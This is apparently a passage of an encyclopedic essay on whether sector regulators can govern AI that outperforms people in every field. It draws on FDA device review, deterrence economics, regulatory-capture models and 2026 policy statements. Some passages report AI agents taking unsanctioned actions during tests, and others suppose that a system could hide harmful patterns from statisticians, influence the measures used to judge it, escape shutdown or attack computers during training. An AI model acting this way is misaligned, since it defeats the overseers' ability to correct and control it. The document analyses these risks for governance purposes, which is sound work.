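# Whether sector-by-sector regulation can govern AI that exceeds human ability in every field

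## Sector rules, general rules and the AI systems in question

Sector-by-sector regulation governs a technology through the separate bodies and laws of each field in which people use it. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) oversees medicines and medical devices, the Federal Aviation Administration oversees aircraft, and several agencies share the supervision of banks. Most countries have some version of this arrangement, so the officials who write the rules for a product such as a pacemaker have some expertise in its field.

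Artificial intelligence (AI) strains sector-by-sector regulation because one program can now work in many fields. Developers can build general-purpose AI into products of every sort, and some hope to make systems that would outperform people at all mental work. Opinion on what governments should do divides roughly three ways. One camp would rely on the existing sector regulators. Another would add rules that apply to AI whatever the field of use (often called horizontal regulation), aimed at the most capable systems and their makers. A third would ban such systems. No one has shown that any existing system outperforms people in every field, so the evidence in this dispute is indirect and comes from present AI and older industries.

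### How a sector regulator works

IDx-DR is a program that examines photographs of the back of the eye and reports whether a person with diabetes has more than mild diabetic retinopathy, a disease of the retina that can cause blindness. The FDA authorised it in April 2018. According to Retinal Physician's *FDA Approves First AI Device to Detect Diabetic Retinopathy*, it was the first authorised device to give a screening decision without a clinician also interpreting the image.

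The FDA's mandate comes from the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which covers medical devices, including software that diagnoses a disease. The FDA set the standard when it authorised the product, by creating a new device type for it and writing a list of "special controls". According to the decision summary, reproduced in Innolitics' *IDx-DR*, these controls require an analysis of how the software could fail, clinical data on its accuracy, a training programme for operators, and a label warning users not to screen for any other disease with it. The FDA's *Medical Devices; Ophthalmic Devices; Classification of the Retinal Diagnostic Software Device* (2022), a final order, later put the device type into class II, the middle of three risk classes, with those controls attached.

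For the test before sale, the company enrolled 900 adults with diabetes at ten primary-care sites. The camera operators had never photographed an eye before and received four hours of training. A professional photographer then photographed the same patients with a different camera, and three expert readers graded those images by majority vote without seeing the software's answers. The software was judged against their grades. It had to reach 85% sensitivity (the share of diseased patients it catches) and 82.5% specificity (the share of patients without the disease it clears). Of the 819 patients with usable results, 198 had the disease, and the software caught 173 of them, or 87.4%. Its specificity was 89.5%. The margin on sensitivity was thin, and the 95% confidence interval, 81.9% to 92.9%, extended below the pass mark.

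The FDA continues to oversee a device after it is sold. The company had to file a protocol stating how large a change to the software would require a new submission. Under the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), makers of AI devices can agree on future changes with the agency in advance. The lawyers Brown and Szewczyk (2025) explain in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* that a change covered by such a plan needs no new application. The agency also collects reports of harm. Its *TPLC*, a public record of each device type over its life, lists one adverse-event report for retinopathy software, from 2025. The report concerned glaucoma and raised eye pressure, and IDx-DR's label warns that the program does not look for glaucoma. The single report may mean that these products do little harm, or that few people file reports.

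A maker that sells such software without authorisation, or markets it for a disease that the FDA's review did not cover, breaks the Act. The government can then go to court to seize the product, stop its sale or punish the maker.

### What can bring a rule into play

Every step in that example starts from the maker's statement of what the product is for, but a lawmaker can base a rule on other facts. Suppose one company trains a large model and sells access to it. A hospital uses the model to read eye photographs, a bank to score loan applicants, and a programmer to write code for a web shop.

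| Trigger | The rule applies when | Effect on the three customers |
|---|---|---|
| Sector | the model enters a field that has its own regulator | The hospital's use falls to the medical-device regulator and the bank's to the banking supervisor, each under its own law. The programmer has no regulator. |
| Use | someone puts the model to a listed purpose, in any field | Diagnosis and credit scoring are likely to be on the list. Code for a web shop is not. |
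| Capability | the model is able to do a listed thing, such as help someone make a pathogen, whether or not anyone asks it to | The developer has duties before any of the three gets access, and all three receive the same restricted model. |
| Compute | training the model took more than a set amount of calculation | The developer has duties because of the training run. What the customers do with the model makes no difference. |
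| Company | the developer's size or spending passes a set line | The developer has duties across its business, which can include small models that a compute trigger would miss. |

Lawyers speak of use-based rules, capability-based rules and, where the company is the trigger, entity-based rules. Sector and use triggers give nearly the same result for the hospital and the bank, but different results where an activity has no regulator of its own. The European Union's AI Act of 2024, for example, attaches duties to AI used in hiring, which happens in every industry.

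One practical advantage of capability triggers is that a developer or inspector can test for a dangerous ability before release, whereas an authority can punish misuse only after it happens. Lawmakers have mostly banned uses instead. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, counted 127 prohibitions on AI in the places they studied. Of these, 90 forbid a use, 24 a capability and 13 a harmful outcome. About half of the bans on uses are in binding law, compared with a fifth of the bans on capabilities.

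A compute threshold is a set number of floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps of training. The EU sets it at 10^25 FLOP, while South Korea and California set it at 10^26. The threshold is easy to state and check, and it applies before anyone has been harmed. Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026), in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, grant those advantages but object that compute is a poor proxy for danger. A threshold can cover a harmless climate model that needs a great deal of calculation and miss a bot that needs little but spreads falsehoods. Developers also now gain much of their improvement after the main training run, according to the International AI Safety Report, an expert assessment of February 2026 cited by Xavier (2026) in *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector*.

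An entity-based rule avoids the problem of measuring each model, but it misses a small firm with a dangerous product. Lawmakers can combine triggers, as in California's frontier law, which uses compute to identify the models it covers and revenue to identify the developers with heavier duties.

### General-purpose and task-specific AI

The choice of trigger matters much less for a program like IDx-DR, whose sector, use and capability are practically the same. Wang and colleagues call such a system task-specific. Its developers train it on examples with known answers to make one kind of prediction. Developers train a general-purpose model mostly by having it fill in missing pieces of text or other data, and it can then do many tasks for which no one specifically trained it. Wang and colleagues find four differences between the two kinds of system that matter to a regulator.

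One difficulty is the generality of the models. Programs that screen job applicants, borrowers and tenants all help make decisions about people, so the same requirements for bias, notice and explanation suit all of them. A general-purpose model can do that work, but it can also write children's stories, draft legal documents and produce code, where the concerns are unsuitable material, invented facts and security holes. These uses share the model's technical properties, such as its size and the compute behind it. According to the paper, rules aimed at the model therefore tend to be broad but shallow.

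General-purpose models are also harder to test. The retinopathy trial had a fixed input, a fixed question and an answer key, so another team could repeat it and expect a similar score. A general-purpose model has no single task to score, so evaluators give it sets of questions meant to measure broad abilities such as reasoning. Those questions are often very different from the work people give it. A different prompt, or further training by a customer, can also change the result. Wang and colleagues conclude that testing the model on its own will tend to miss harms that appear only in a particular setting.

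General-purpose AI also raises issues in areas of law that task-specific AI hardly touched. It can reproduce copyrighted work, invent libels about real people, clone voices for fraud, and perhaps make it easier to build biological or chemical weapons. Copyright courts and weapons inspectors have their own doctrines and experts, and very different tolerances for risk. This favours specialised bodies, since a single AI office could not easily hold all that knowledge.

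The last difference is who is responsible. The maker of IDx-DR knew what its customers would do with it. One company may train a general-purpose model, another adapt it, a third build it into an application and a fourth use that application. The developer cannot foresee most of the final uses, and courts usually limit liability to harms that a defendant could foresee. Under American product law, a supplier of parts is generally liable for an injury only if the part itself was defective or the supplier took a substantial role in fitting it into the product. That rule depends on a court being able to tell the part from the finished product, which is hard after a customer has retrained a model. The EU addresses this by treating a business that substantially modifies a system, or changes its purpose, as the provider.

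Wang and colleagues recommend that governments regulate uses and consequences. They would accept rules based on technical properties only where rules on use are demonstrably impractical, the risk is severe, plausible and traceable to the technology itself, and the benefits outweigh the harms. Their reasoning is most convincing for ordinary harms such as biased hiring. It is less convincing for harms such as help with a weapon, because every customer who gets the model could pose that danger, and their exception seems written for such cases. Much of the disagreement over highly capable AI is about how often that exception would apply.

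### Ability beyond people in every field

Superhuman AI, which many sources call superintelligence, is AI that outperforms the best people in every field of mental work. A system that is worse than the best tax lawyers at tax law does not qualify, even if it leads in every other field. Generality is a separate property that describes the range of tasks a system can do. Schwab and colleagues point out that a general-purpose model need not be frontier AI, the term for the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time. Even a frontier model can do some jobs worse than a competent person.

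The definition matters to regulators because an AI that met it would widen the knowledge gap, the difference between what a regulator knows about a technology and what its makers, its users or the technology itself can work out. The retinopathy trial treated the verdict of three human readers as correct. If a program read retinas better than any specialist, the same trial would score some of its right answers as mistakes.

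Present systems fall short of the definition, but it is hard to say how far. As Xavier relates, the International AI Safety Report of February 2026 described capabilities as improving fast but "jagged": leading systems did very well in difficult areas of mathematics, programming and science but still failed at some kinds of counting, at spatial reasoning and at recovering from errors in long tasks. Developers have since released newer models, so these particular failures may be out of date. Schwab and colleagues report that by July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute and two leading developers had each published accounts of AI agents taking unsanctioned action against real systems and people during tests, and that the institute alone recorded nineteen such events in ten test runs. Those events are worrying because they show that systems can act in ways their testers did not intend, but they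 do not show superiority in every field. Forecasts help little, because the OECD's scenarios for 2030, which Xavier also summarises, range from a plateau to accelerating progress, and the OECD says that present evidence cannot rule out any of them.

### Who relies on what in late 2026

In 2023 the Carnegie Endowment, an American research institute, contrasted horizontal regulation, in which one law covers the many effects of AI, with vertical regulation, in which separate laws address separate applications. It found no government that used only one approach, and that is still true.

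At the federal level, the United States relies on sector agencies, which had applied their existing rules to software in employment, credit and housing for years before chatbots arrived. The White House framework and the Carolina Principles both favour leaving AI to such agencies, while a few states, including California, have passed laws on frontier developers. One weakness of the federal approach, noted in Carnegie's 2023 analysis, is that a new administration can reverse an agency's reading of the law, as happened with the duty to explain algorithmic credit decisions.

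The United Kingdom has followed a sector-led policy since 2018, when its government said that "existing sector-specific regulators are best placed" to judge what their fields need. Roberts, Babuta and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence regulation in the United Kingdom*, describe how a 2023 White Paper kept that policy and added five principles for regulators to apply, including safety, fairness and accountability. The principles had no statutory force and gave the regulators no new powers. Roberts and colleagues liked the approach's flexibility but thought it riskiest for general-purpose systems, which affect several sectors at once. Schwab and colleagues' figures for July 2026 support that concern. The UK had twelve binding provisions relevant to general-purpose AI, all in two statutes on online safety and on crime and policing, and none put a duty on model developers. The AI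 Security Institute tests frontier models, but only those that companies choose to submit, and it has no statutory mandate.

The European Union has gone furthest towards cross-cutting regulation. Its AI Act bans some uses, puts duties on high-risk ones, and places separate duties on general-purpose models, with heavier ones above the compute threshold. Lawmakers have postponed parts of the law. China, as Carnegie described it in 2023, had leaned towards vertical regulation, with one regulation for recommendation algorithms and another for synthetic content. Both regulations required developers to enter their algorithms in a central registry, which gave officials a common source of information across the separate rules.

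Schwab and colleagues studied AI provisions in twenty "middle powers", including the EU, the UK, Japan, India, Brazil and Kenya. The group excludes the United States and China, and its members host no frontier developer, so they must deal with models built elsewhere. The researchers read the original legal texts up to 30 July 2026 and recorded every provision on four subjects: assessing large-scale risks, testing, prohibitions and their monitoring, and reporting serious incidents. They found 382 provisions in 101 instruments, including strategies, guidance and unpassed bills as well as laws. Only 85 of the provisions, or 22%, are binding. The EU has 26 of those and Brazil has 18, while ten of the twenty jurisdictions have none of their own.

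Twenty-five of the 101 instruments govern a single sector, and they contain 97 of the provisions. Sector regulation is therefore common, and in finance it has some strength. All five financial instruments are guidance, but fifteen of their 21 provisions come from supervisors who can enforce them, because a supervisor will raise a bank's failure to follow its advice at the next inspection. Sector regulation rarely reaches the companies that build the models. Only four of the 97 sector provisions concern testing the general-purpose model, and none of these is enforceable.

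Of the 144 public bodies that the study lists, nine are dedicated AI regulators, and about four in five existed before they took on AI. Only the EU and South Korea use a property of the model to decide which models a rule covers. In South Korea, a model must meet three conditions to be covered, one of which is a threshold of 10^26 FLOP.

These counts have limits. The researchers chose the jurisdictions for variety and warn against generalising from them. They left out defence and national security, and they based their categories partly on EU law, which makes the EU look better in the comparison. They also recorded what the texts require, which can differ considerably from practice. They found no binding law on general-purpose AI in Japan, but a Japanese expert told them that companies take guidance from a ministry to mean "obey". The central bank's guidance on AI in the United Arab Emirates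 is also binding in practice, because a bank that disregards it risks losing its licence.

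## The argument from what regulators know

Sector regulators justify their powers mostly by their expertise. The FDA's reviewers could examine the trial behind IDx-DR, which few patients or family doctors would have had the time or training to do. If AI came to outperform the best specialists in every field, expertise would no longer set the regulator apart, and one argument against sector-by-sector regulation starts there. It has four steps:

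1. People who use a complex technology cannot judge its safety for themselves.
2. A regulator protects them because it can judge the technology better than they can.
3. Superhuman AI removes that advantage, since no official would understand it better than its users do.
4. Rules that rely on the advantage therefore fail.

This conclusion covers only rules that rely on an official's better judgement. It would count against sector regulation as a whole only if regulators protected people in no other way. *The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2005), a survey of the economics of law enforcement, gives several other reasons for having public enforcers. Victims often cannot tell who injured them. Private investigators would struggle to profit from expensive tools such as fingerprint databases, so they would build too few. Gathering evidence or stopping a violator may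 also take force, which governments do not want private parties to use. None of these reasons requires an official to understand a product better than its buyer. The FDA would still have the power to seize an unauthorised device however advanced AI became, but its power to demand test data would be of little use if nobody at the agency could interpret the data.

The premise about users also leaves out people harmed by someone else's use. Polinsky and Shavell give the example of a firm that can either discharge a pollutant or pay to haul it to a disposal site. Even if the firm knows exactly how much damage the pollutant does, a regulator helps by making it pay for damage to others, and the regulator can do the same to a person who uses a chatbot to write fraudulent letters.

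### What a regulator needs to know

The word "judge" in the argument can mean several things. A regulator may need to know more about a product than its users do. It may need only to check the maker's claims, or only to recognise a bad outcome once it has happened.

A regulator can have one of these abilities without another. To check IDx-DR, the FDA needed results from enough patients and a set of answers it trusted, but it did not need to know how to build the system. Checking is often much easier than doing. People who could never have solved a sudoku can confirm the solution in a minute. Recognising a bad outcome can be easier still. Nobody needs training in aerodynamics to see that an aircraft has crashed, although investigators may need months to find out why.

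Superhuman AI would end any advantage in knowledge that officials have over users, because users could get better answers from the system than from any agency. That loss would matter less than it seems, because governments already regulate finance even though, as Awrey and Judge observe in *Eastern Medicine for Western Finance*, regulators and market actors alike often have only a fraction of the information that bears on their decisions. Losing the ability to check makers would be more serious. Whether officials would lose it depends on how much easier it is to check work than to do it, and experiments with weak checkers and stronger models have so far only partly answered that question.

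Regulators would still notice obvious disasters, but they might miss a harm spread thinly over many people. If a system gave slightly worse cancer advice to one group of patients, only someone with good statistics would notice, and a system that outperformed every statistician might be able to hide the pattern. The argument would threaten regulation most if regulators could not recognise bad outcomes, but that version is the hardest to establish. The version most clearly true of superhuman AI, that it would know more than its users, threatens regulation least.

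Lawmakers can also choose how much a regulator has to know. Polinsky and Shavell compare strict liability, under which a firm pays whenever it causes harm, with fault-based liability, under which it pays only if it also failed to meet a standard of conduct. The state needs to know only the harm to apply strict liability, but to apply a fault standard it must also know what the firm gained, since harmful conduct counts as a fault only when the gain is too small to justify it. In the pollution example, the firm gains by avoiding the cost of haulage. Under strict liability, a developer whose medical AI injured a patient would pay without any official having to decide whether the design was reasonable. But a court would still have to trace the injury to the system, and the payment would come after the injury.

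### Deterrence when inspectors miss violations

Economists have a formula that shows how much ignorance a system of penalties can bear. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay first published in 1968, treated breaking the law as an ordinary choice. A person does it if the expected benefit is greater than what he could get by spending his time and resources on something else. Becker meant this to cover tax evasion and traffic offences as well as robbery and murder. For a firm that is indifferent to risk, the choice reduces to a comparison between its gain from the violation, *g*, and the expected fine, which is the chance of having to pay, *p*, times the fine, *f*. The firm complies if

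*p* × *f* ≥ *g*

A regulator's ignorance lowers *p*. The firm pays only if an inspector examines the system and recognises the violation, so *p* is the chance of inspection times the chance of recognition. Suppose a violation is worth $10 million to a firm and the regulator inspects half of all firms.

| Chance that the inspector recognises the violation | Chance that the firm pays | Smallest fine that deters it | Smallest fine if the regulator inspected every firm |
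|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.4 | $25 million | $12.5 million |
| 0.1 | 0.05 | $200 million | $100 million |
| 0.01 | 0.005 | $2 billion | $1 billion |

The numbers are illustrative, since nobody can yet measure how well inspectors would do against superhuman AI, but they show that more inspections are a weak substitute for competent ones. Inspecting every firm instead of half of them halves the necessary fine, while a fall in recognition from 0.8 to 0.01 multiplies it by eighty.

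Becker's analysis seems to imply that a regulator could make up for recognising few violations by imposing larger fines. Catching offenders costs public money and raising a fine costs almost nothing, so if offenders are indifferent to risk, the cheapest policy combines a small chance of conviction with a very large penalty.

But a firm cannot pay more than it has. If the firm in the table is worth $1 billion, a $2 billion fine deters it no more than a $1 billion fine. Its expected loss is then $5 million, half of what it gains by breaking the rule. More generally, fines can deter a firm only if the chance of paying is at least the gain divided by the firm's wealth. For a firm worth $1 billion, the chance must be at least 1% if the gain is $10 million, so fines can work even if there is much the regulator doesn't know. If the gain is $500 million, the chance must be at least 50%. The developers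 of the most capable systems may be closer to the second case if being first to market is worth a large part of the company.

Polinsky and Shavell show that once a fine equals the offender's entire wealth, it can be worth adding a prison sentence. The threat costs the least under a fault standard, because if everyone meets the standard, nobody goes to prison. But regulators also need to know the most under a fault standard, because they have to know what good conduct would have been.

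Polinsky and Shavell cite research suggesting that very large penalties may also make juries less willing to convict and lead offenders to work harder to avoid detection. A firm that owned superhuman AI could use it to do this, so the chance of recognition might fall as the fine rose. Becker reports two studies of seven serious crimes in American states, which generally found that people respond more to the chance of conviction than to the size of the penalty. Companies may not behave like the people in those studies, but if they did, a 5% chance of a $200 million fine would deter them less than a 40% chance of a $25 million fine.

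The simple formula also ignores wrongful accusations. Suppose an inspector who recognises a tenth of violations also wrongly faults one compliant firm in twenty. A firm then risks a fine either way, and only the difference between the two risks gives it a reason to comply. With half of all firms inspected, that difference is 0.025, and the necessary fine rises from $200 million to $400 million. If the inspector were no more likely to fault a violator than a compliant firm, no fine would give firms a reason to comply. Wrongful accusations are a real possibility with superhuman AI if inspectors judge its answers against those of human experts, as happened in the retinopathy trial.

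Regulators seldom know what a firm gains from a violation. Polinsky and Shavell recommend basing the fine on the harm instead, by dividing the harm by the chance that the firm will have to pay. The firm then breaks the rule only if its gain exceeds the harm. This requires less knowledge, but the fine may be more than the firm can pay. Almost no company could pay the right fine for a harm of $100 billion, even if the regulator caught every violation. Fines would therefore be inadequate against a catastrophe however much officials knew.

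### When the firm knows and the regulator does not

The deterrence formula assumes the rule is already set, but a regulator that understands little has to learn from the industry what to require. *The regulation and self-regulation of a complex industry* (McCarty 2017) models this situation mathematically. In the model, a legislature decides whether to give an agency power over a firm. The subject is complex, meaning that the firm holds nearly all the knowledge of what different policies would do, and the agency can learn only by watching how the firm regulates itself.

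The main result is that the more complex the subject, the closer the outcome comes to what the firm would have chosen. A second result is that a firm invests less in regulating itself when the agency's aims differ from its own, because it fears that the agency will use the investment for its own ends. An AI developer in that position might run fewer tests for dangerous abilities, since each test would give the agency grounds for a stricter limit, and a tough regulator could therefore end up knowing less than a friendly one.

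The model describes a regulator that understands a technology less well than its maker does, so it does not cover a technology that neither understands. If the developer of a superhuman system understood it no better than the agency did, the agency would learn much less from watching the developer's precautions. McCarty's result also concerns a bias towards the firm's wishes, which can be large or small, whereas the four-step argument concludes that rules fail.

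McCarty had already examined the problem in financial regulation, in the chapter *Complexity, capacity, and capture* (2013). After the financial crisis that began in 2007, some reformers wanted to restructure the industry by breaking up large banks or limiting the products they could sell. Others wanted governments to keep out, and a middle group wanted to keep the industry's structure and give agencies more capacity and power. The Dodd-Frank Act mostly followed the middle group's approach. Restructuring had an advantage for regulators who know less than the industry, because an official can establish whether a bank also runs an investment business far more easily than whether its risk model is sound. In *Structural Reform as Antidote to Complexity Capture*, Weber (2012) proposed structural rules as the remedy when complexity leaves a regulator dependent on the industry.

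In *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, the conclusion to the book that contains McCarty's chapter, Moss and Carpenter draw a more optimistic lesson from the chapter. Officials who honestly pursue the public interest may favour the industry in a complex field because they need its information. Even so, the public may be better off than under a ban or with no regulation at all.

They also give a way to say when a weakened regulator is worth keeping. Let *B* be the benefits of a regulation, *K* its costs and *η* the least net benefit that would justify having it. Let *C* be what the public loses through the industry's influence. The regulation is still worth having if

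*B* − *K* − *C* ≥ *η*

If a rule's benefits are 100, its costs 30 and the required net benefit 10, the public can lose up to 60 before it should prefer to do without the rule. Moss and Carpenter wrote this test for regulatory capture, in which an industry bends a regulator away from the public interest, but one can count losses from ignorance in the same way. For rules to fail in the sense that the four-step argument needs, losses from ignorance must use up the whole margin.

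Moss and Carpenter suspect that such complete failures are rare among existing agencies. They add that American drug regulation overcame its dependence on company information, so regulators facing complexity need not choose between a ban and no rules. But their cases all involve people overseeing other people, and superhuman AI would be a harder test.

### When nobody can follow the reasoning

Rost, who runs an institute that studies the governance of advanced AI, argues in *Evaluating Bounded Superintelligent Authority in Multi-Level Governance* (2026) that theories of government have always assumed "cognitive comparability", meaning that those who govern and those who obey have the same kind of mind. A diligent citizen can follow a judge's 200-page opinion, but perhaps no one could follow the reasoning of a system far beyond human ability.

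The paper tests the assumption on an imagined case in which a superintelligent system holds a limited public office, such as verifying compliance with a treaty. A constitution restricts the system's powers, and human institutions must periodically renew the office and can suspend or dissolve it. Rost also supposes that the system at least tries to do its job. The paper examines this arrangement on six dimensions and treats failure on any one as enough to reject it.

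| Dimension | What it requires | Rost's finding for the superintelligent official | Kind of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Citizens can assess the reasons for decisions | Fails if the reasoning is beyond human understanding; hidden reasoning alone is a solvable problem | Needs new political theory |
| Accountability | The official's reasoning is open, it must justify itself, and it can face sanctions | All three weaken together | Depends on technical progress |
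| Corrigibility | People can correct the official or shut it down | No one has shown how to guarantee this, though the system might choose to accept correction | Depends on technical progress (disputed) |
| Non-domination | People can contest decisions and keep control | The gap in ability itself gives the system power to interfere at will | Needs new political theory |
| Subsidiarity | A higher authority does only what lower ones cannot | The system does everything better, so its remit keeps growing | Better institutions might solve it |
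| Resilience | Government survives the failure of one part | One system becomes a single point of failure | Better institutions might solve it |

The most useful part of Rost's work for the question of regulation is its account of accountability. Legislators do not understand monetary policy as well as central bankers do, but they can compare inflation with the target, question the bank's officials and replace them. If the bank explains itself badly, the other two checks still work. With a system far more capable than its overseers, all three checks depend on the overseers' ability to evaluate its performance for themselves, so the checks fail together once the overseers lose that ability. Judging the system by results does not solve the problem, because the system might influence the measures people use to judge it, and it might be the only one able to tell whether those measures capture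 what people care about.

Rost's conclusion is partly true by definition, because Rost defines a "radical" gap in ability as one where overseers can no longer evaluate the system well enough to sustain the usual checks. Rost answers a related objection, that a framework taken from democratic theory was bound to reject rule by a machine, by pointing out that existing institutions get mixed results on the same six dimensions. That is a fair reply, but it does not show whether superhuman AI would produce a radical gap in a field like aviation safety, where crashes are easy to count. The paper contains no experiments and, as Rost acknowledges, treats its historical cases briefly.

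Rost's example of reasoning that is hidden rather than incomprehensible is COMPAS, a program that American courts have used to estimate whether an offender will commit another crime. Its developer kept the method a trade secret. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to use it with warnings about its limitations. The method was simple enough for people to understand, so a law requiring disclosure could have solved the problem. Much of what regulators do not know about present AI may also be merely hidden. Rost concedes that if the same were true of advanced systems' reasoning, the failure of legitimacy would become a technical problem that researchers could solve.

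The imagined official governs people, whereas a regulator of AI is a person with authority over a machine and its maker. That reversal removes some of the failures. Officials' own reasons would still be human, so legitimacy would be in doubt only if they acted on AI advice they could not understand. Subsidiarity would not be an issue, because nobody would be transferring public powers to the system. Non-domination would matter only if the system could escape control, since a machine that people can reliably switch off cannot interfere at will.

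The concern about corrigibility applies as fully to AI products as to AI officials, because an order to withdraw a dangerous system works only if someone can enforce it. The concern about accountability applies only partly to products, because regulators can hold a company responsible. Its directors can testify, pay fines and lose their jobs, none of which a machine can do in the same sense. But their testimony helps only if they understand the system, and fines require an inspector who recognises violations, so checks on the company still depend largely on someone being able to evaluate the machine. Rost makes a similar point about present systems, arguing that officials can inspect the outputs of large language models, the programs behind chatbots, but cannot fully trace the reasoning inside them. Rost also argues that checks can fail together wherever the gap between a system and its overseers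 grows faster than the tools for interpreting the system improve.

The argument from resilience also carries over, although here it counts against a single AI agency. Rost draws on a tradition in political science which holds that many overlapping authorities are less likely to all fail at once than one central authority is to fail. By that reasoning, separate sector bodies are more resilient than a single agency, whose mistakes would reach every field. The advantage shrinks if the sector bodies all rely on the same test.

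### Why ignorance alone does not count against sectors

None of the four steps mentions sectors. If no official can judge superhuman AI better than its users can, then neither can an official at a national AI agency, a judge, or an independent verifier (a private body that the government licenses to audit AI developers). The argument therefore doesn't support replacing sector regulators with a central one, because it applies equally to both.

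Economists of the Austrian school have long made a similar argument, called the "knowledge problem", against government regulation in general. Kidd (2022), in *No Perfect Solutions for Market Imperfections*, holds that industries also face this problem when they regulate themselves, though less severely. For a reader who accepts the four steps, this could be a reason to let AI developers regulate themselves, but not if the AI is superhuman, because its developers might understand it no better than anyone else.

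Some rules avoid the problem because applying them takes little judgement. An official can apply a compute threshold without knowing what the model can do, although lawmakers need some knowledge of which systems are dangerous if they are to set the threshold well.

A case against sector regulators in particular needs further premises. One concerns the model's breadth of ability, which counts against sector regulation only if some of the danger lies outside every regulator's field, or in a combination of abilities that no single regulator examines. For example, a medical regulator would test a general-purpose model on diagnosis and a bank supervisor would test it on lending, but possibly neither would test whether it could break into computer networks.

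Another premise is that expertise is scattered. If a country divides fifty people who can test advanced AI among ten agencies, each agency gets five, which may be too few to do the work. This premise is hard to reconcile with the claim that no official can judge superhuman AI, because pooling officials helps only if they can judge the system to some extent and do better together. In the deterrence example, if pooling raised the chance of recognition from 0.01 to 0.1, the necessary fine would fall from $2 billion to $200 million, which a large company could pay. So anyone who uses scattered expertise to argue for a central agency has to give up the strongest version of the argument from ignorance.

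The remaining premise is that harm can come before deployment. The FDA's authority over IDx-DR began when its maker claimed it could detect a disease. A system could attack outside computers during training, before anyone had sold it for any purpose and perhaps before any sector regulator had authority over it. Without legal authority, an agency could not act even if it understood the system perfectly.

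These premises are independent and support different reforms. Scattered expertise is a reason to pool the testers, which a government could do through a hub-and-spoke model, in which one central body builds tests and expertise and the sector regulators apply them. Harm before deployment is a reason to put duties on developers, which can exist alongside the laws on medicines and banks. The argument from ignorance would favour a ban only if even the pooled experts could not recognise a dangerous system or a broken rule, in which case a central AI agency would fail too.

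## The case for leaving AI to sector regulators

Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman from California with a master's degree in AI, is one of the main advocates of sector regulation in Congress. He thinks it is easier to teach an agency something about AI than to teach AI companies what the agency knows about medicine or hiring. Defenders of sector regulation seldom claim that officials understand AI better than the companies that build it. "We can't expect all of our sectoral regulators to be experts on AI," Obernolte told an industry conference in April 2025, according to Nextgov's *Obernolte calls on fellow lawmakers to tackle sector-specific AI regulation* (2025).

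### The White House and the G20

In its *National Policy Framework* (2026), published on 20 March, the Trump White House recommended that Congress "not create any new federal rulemaking body to regulate AI". It wanted Congress to leave AI applications in each sector to "existing regulatory bodies with subject matter expertise" and to industry-led standards. It also asked for regulatory sandboxes, in which companies try out a product under supervision with some rules relaxed.

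Some of the recommendations go beyond sector regulation. AI services that minors are likely to use would have to include features against sexual exploitation and self-harm, whatever the service is for, and national security agencies would need enough technical skill to understand frontier models. The White House also wanted Congress to stop states from regulating AI development, because development crosses state lines and affects foreign policy. If Congress adopted the whole package, a regulator would still oversee a hospital's use of a model, but no regulator would be responsible for overseeing the model's training. The security agencies could consult the developer about the training.

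On 2 September 2026, ministers from the G20, a group of the world's largest economies, backed a looser version of the sector approach at a meeting in Chapel Hill, North Carolina. They undertook to apply existing sector frameworks "where appropriate", on the grounds that sector bodies have "domain expertise, enforcement tools, and contextual understanding of risks". *The Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies* (2026), which records these commitments, also says that new rules should fill gaps existing law cannot cover, and that governments should count the benefits lost when a rule delays a technology and revise old rules that no longer fit.

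The Principles do not call on countries to avoid creating new regulatory bodies for AI, and neither does the longer statement that the G20 ministers issued with them. A country could therefore follow the Principles and still set up an AI regulator to deal with the gaps, though the White House would not allow one in the United States. Business Standard reported that the Principles do include such a call, and TechRepublic made the same claim in the headline *G20 Backs U.S. Push to Avoid New AI Regulators*. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, kept closer to the official wording.

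Howard Lutnick, the American commerce secretary, called the agreement "a historic moment of unity" in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *G20 Innovation Ministerial Concludes with Consensus Statement* (2026). The ministers probably agreed partly because of phrases like "where appropriate", which the EU can accept without giving up its AI Act. The Principles are not binding, and the ministers left each country free to make its own policy. As of late November 2026, the G20's leaders had not yet adopted the Principles, and they were due to meet on 14 and 15 December, according to WLRN's *The G20 summit is coming to Miami* (2026).

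Some prominent supporters would gain financially from light regulation. Business Standard reported that Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX all backed the administration's hands-off approach at Chapel Hill. Nvidia sells chips for training AI, and OpenAI and Musk's businesses build models. Obernolte's interest is less direct. He has a fortune of nearly $100 million and founded a video-game company, according to the Los Angeles Times' *This California Republican has a plan for controlling AI* (2026), but the company doesn't make frontier models. He has often made his case to business audiences. These interests don't show that the arguments are wrong, and several people who make them, including the academics discussed below, sell neither chips nor models.

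### Risk depends on use

Obernolte's central argument is that nobody can say how risky a model is without knowing what people will do with it. He made this argument in a speech at a policy conference in Washington, which MeriTalk reported and which Whitford (2026), in *US Representative Obernolte calls for 'hub and spoke' AI legislation*, dates to 5 February 2026. A model might be unacceptably risky in a pacemaker and harmless in a video game. "Same model, two different deployments, completely different risk profiles," he said. A single rule for the model would either be strict enough for the pacemaker and burden the game for no reason, or be loose enough for the game and endanger the patient.

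He supported this by saying that the FDA had issued thousands of permits for AI in medical devices. That record is good evidence that a sector regulator can handle AI with a fixed task, such as IDx-DR. It is weaker evidence about general-purpose models, which are harder to test.

The pacemaker comparison works for harms that come from relying on AI, because a patient relies on a pacemaker far more than a player relies on a game. It works less well for harms that a user could cause with any copy of a model. If a general-purpose model can write code for attacking computer networks, a player might persuade a game character that runs on it to do so. The game studio could limit what the character talks about, and many products expose only a small part of what a model can do. But those limits don't help if the same person can use the model directly through its developer.

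### Agencies that know the harm

An agency may recognise the harm a tool does without understanding the tool. *Regulate AI Outcomes, Not AI Tools* (2025), by employment lawyers at Fisher Phillips, summarises a speech in which Obernolte gave the federal agencies for job discrimination and workplace safety as examples. He thought it better to teach these agencies about AI than to teach AI companies discrimination and safety law. The discrimination agency, for instance, can compare how often a hiring program rejects men and women with similar qualifications. It needs the program's decisions and the applicants' records, but does not need to know how the program arrives at its scores.

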